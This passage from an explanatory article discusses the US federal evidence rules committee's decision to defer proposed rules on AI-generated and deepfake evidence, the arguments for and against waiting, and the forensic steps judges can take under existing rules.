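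On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance Rule 707 or publish Rule 901(c). It planned to question technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn instead. Before the June meeting of the committee that reviews its work, Furman reported that a deepfake rule wasn't warranted for now because few courts had faced the problem.

The meeting with outside experts was due in October. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the meeting's purpose as deciding whether the two rules are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. That month, OpenAI warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfake evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026). Meta also warned that deepfakes could cause problems for American courts.

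When OpenAI's checking tool finds no mark in a file, it can't determine whether AI made the file. General chatbots have also done badly at identifying AI-made content. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, used free software to remove the visible logos from 20 videos made with OpenAI's Sora, and ChatGPT failed to identify the videos as AI-made 92.5% of the time. Dedicated detectors may do better.

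The committee now seems more likely to shelve the project than to finish it soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it, amid worries about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI.

### Whether waiting is sensible

Those who want to wait argue that courts have long dealt with forged documents and edited photographs. Presenting a fake is also a crime, which should deter many people. A special rule might encourage defendants to claim that recordings are fake, and the government would then have to hire more experts and delay more trials. Shapiro added that detection and generation are both changing so fast that nobody knows what a rule will need to cover in two years.

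Existing law already achieves much of what the draft's first step would. The Iowa court rejected an unsupported claim without a new rule, and Maryland's highest court said in 2024 that a party offering a recording need not rule out every possible kind of fakery. The New York decision shows that courts can still disagree, but federal judges could already follow the Iowa approach.

Judges can't adopt the second step as easily. When a committee member asked whether judges could apply the draft's approach without an amendment, another pointed out that Rule 901 sets the standard of proof. If a landlord has strong evidence that a recording is fake and the tenant's friend says the voice sounds right, the judge normally has to leave the question to the jury. The argument that existing rules are adequate is weakest in this situation.

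The case for a higher standard is that a judge can hold a hearing before trial, demand the original device and give both sides time to find experts. A judge who remains unsure can also exclude the recording before jurors form an impression that Furman thought would be hard to undo. The case doesn't depend on judges being better than jurors at spotting fakes, and Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's results give no reason to expect that they are.

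Edward Cheng, a law professor, doubts that any of this requires a new rule. He expects that if fakes become common, jurors will learn to trust recordings less and judge a video by the person who vouches for it. Capra replies that many fakes could fool jurors before they learn. Even once they do, they will also trust genuine recordings less. If a woman's doorbell camera filmed an attack while nobody else was there, her best evidence would carry much less weight, even if nobody had a specific reason to doubt it.

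Criminal penalties didn't stop the Texas informant, and they deter only people who expect to be caught. Defendants might benefit from Rule 901(c) as well as misuse it. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, warned the committee that someone could alter surveillance footage to place an innocent person at a crime scene. The federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish the rule for comment without delay.

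Capra's argument for publishing seems stronger than the committee's reasons for waiting. The committee could withdraw the rule if few fakes appeared during the comment period, and it would have saved a year if many did. One member objected that the public expects the committee to publish only rules it is ready to propose, but the committee had already published Rule 707 without deciding whether to adopt it. On Capra's timetable, a draft published in summer 2027 couldn't take effect until December 2029.

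### What judges can do under the present rules

The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute have published a short guide for judges who suspect that evidence is fake. It advises them to ask where the evidence came from, who has had access to it, whether anyone has altered it, and what other evidence supports it. Judges can also set their own deadlines for challenges. These measures require few resources and don't depend on a definition of AI.

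Lars Daniel, a digital forensics expert, recommends examining the device that made the recording as well as the file. On a phone, a genuine photograph usually sits among others, with matching file names, creation times and system records. A screenshot of a threatening message is suspicious if the phone's message database contains no such message. A forger could still photograph a fake on a screen, but would have to fool an examiner who has much more evidence to check.

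Such an examination is expensive, and the person offering the evidence may not control the device. A company can usually afford to hire an analyst, as the Las Vegas casino did, but a tenant may have only a copy of a video that a neighbour sent. If courts routinely require forensic proof, they will exclude some genuine evidence because the person offering it can't afford the examination. A court could reduce this risk by appointing one expert for both sides, though someone would still have to pay the expert.

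State courts don't have to wait for the federal committee. The Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) listed possible versions of both AI rules for discussion in January 2025. Work on the problem is also under way in New York, California and Texas. But Furman noted that states often use the federal rules as a model, so the federal delay may slow some of them.

Rule 901(c) would help little in some of the most urgent cases, even if every state adopted it. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, told NBC News that a spouse could clone a partner's voice, make a threatening message and take it to a courthouse to request a restraining order. Judges "will sign every single time," he said. A judge often has to decide on an emergency order before the accused person can respond, so there may be no one to challenge the recording, which is the first step the draft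 rule requires. The judge could still ask to see the message on the original phone and schedule a prompt hearing with both people present.
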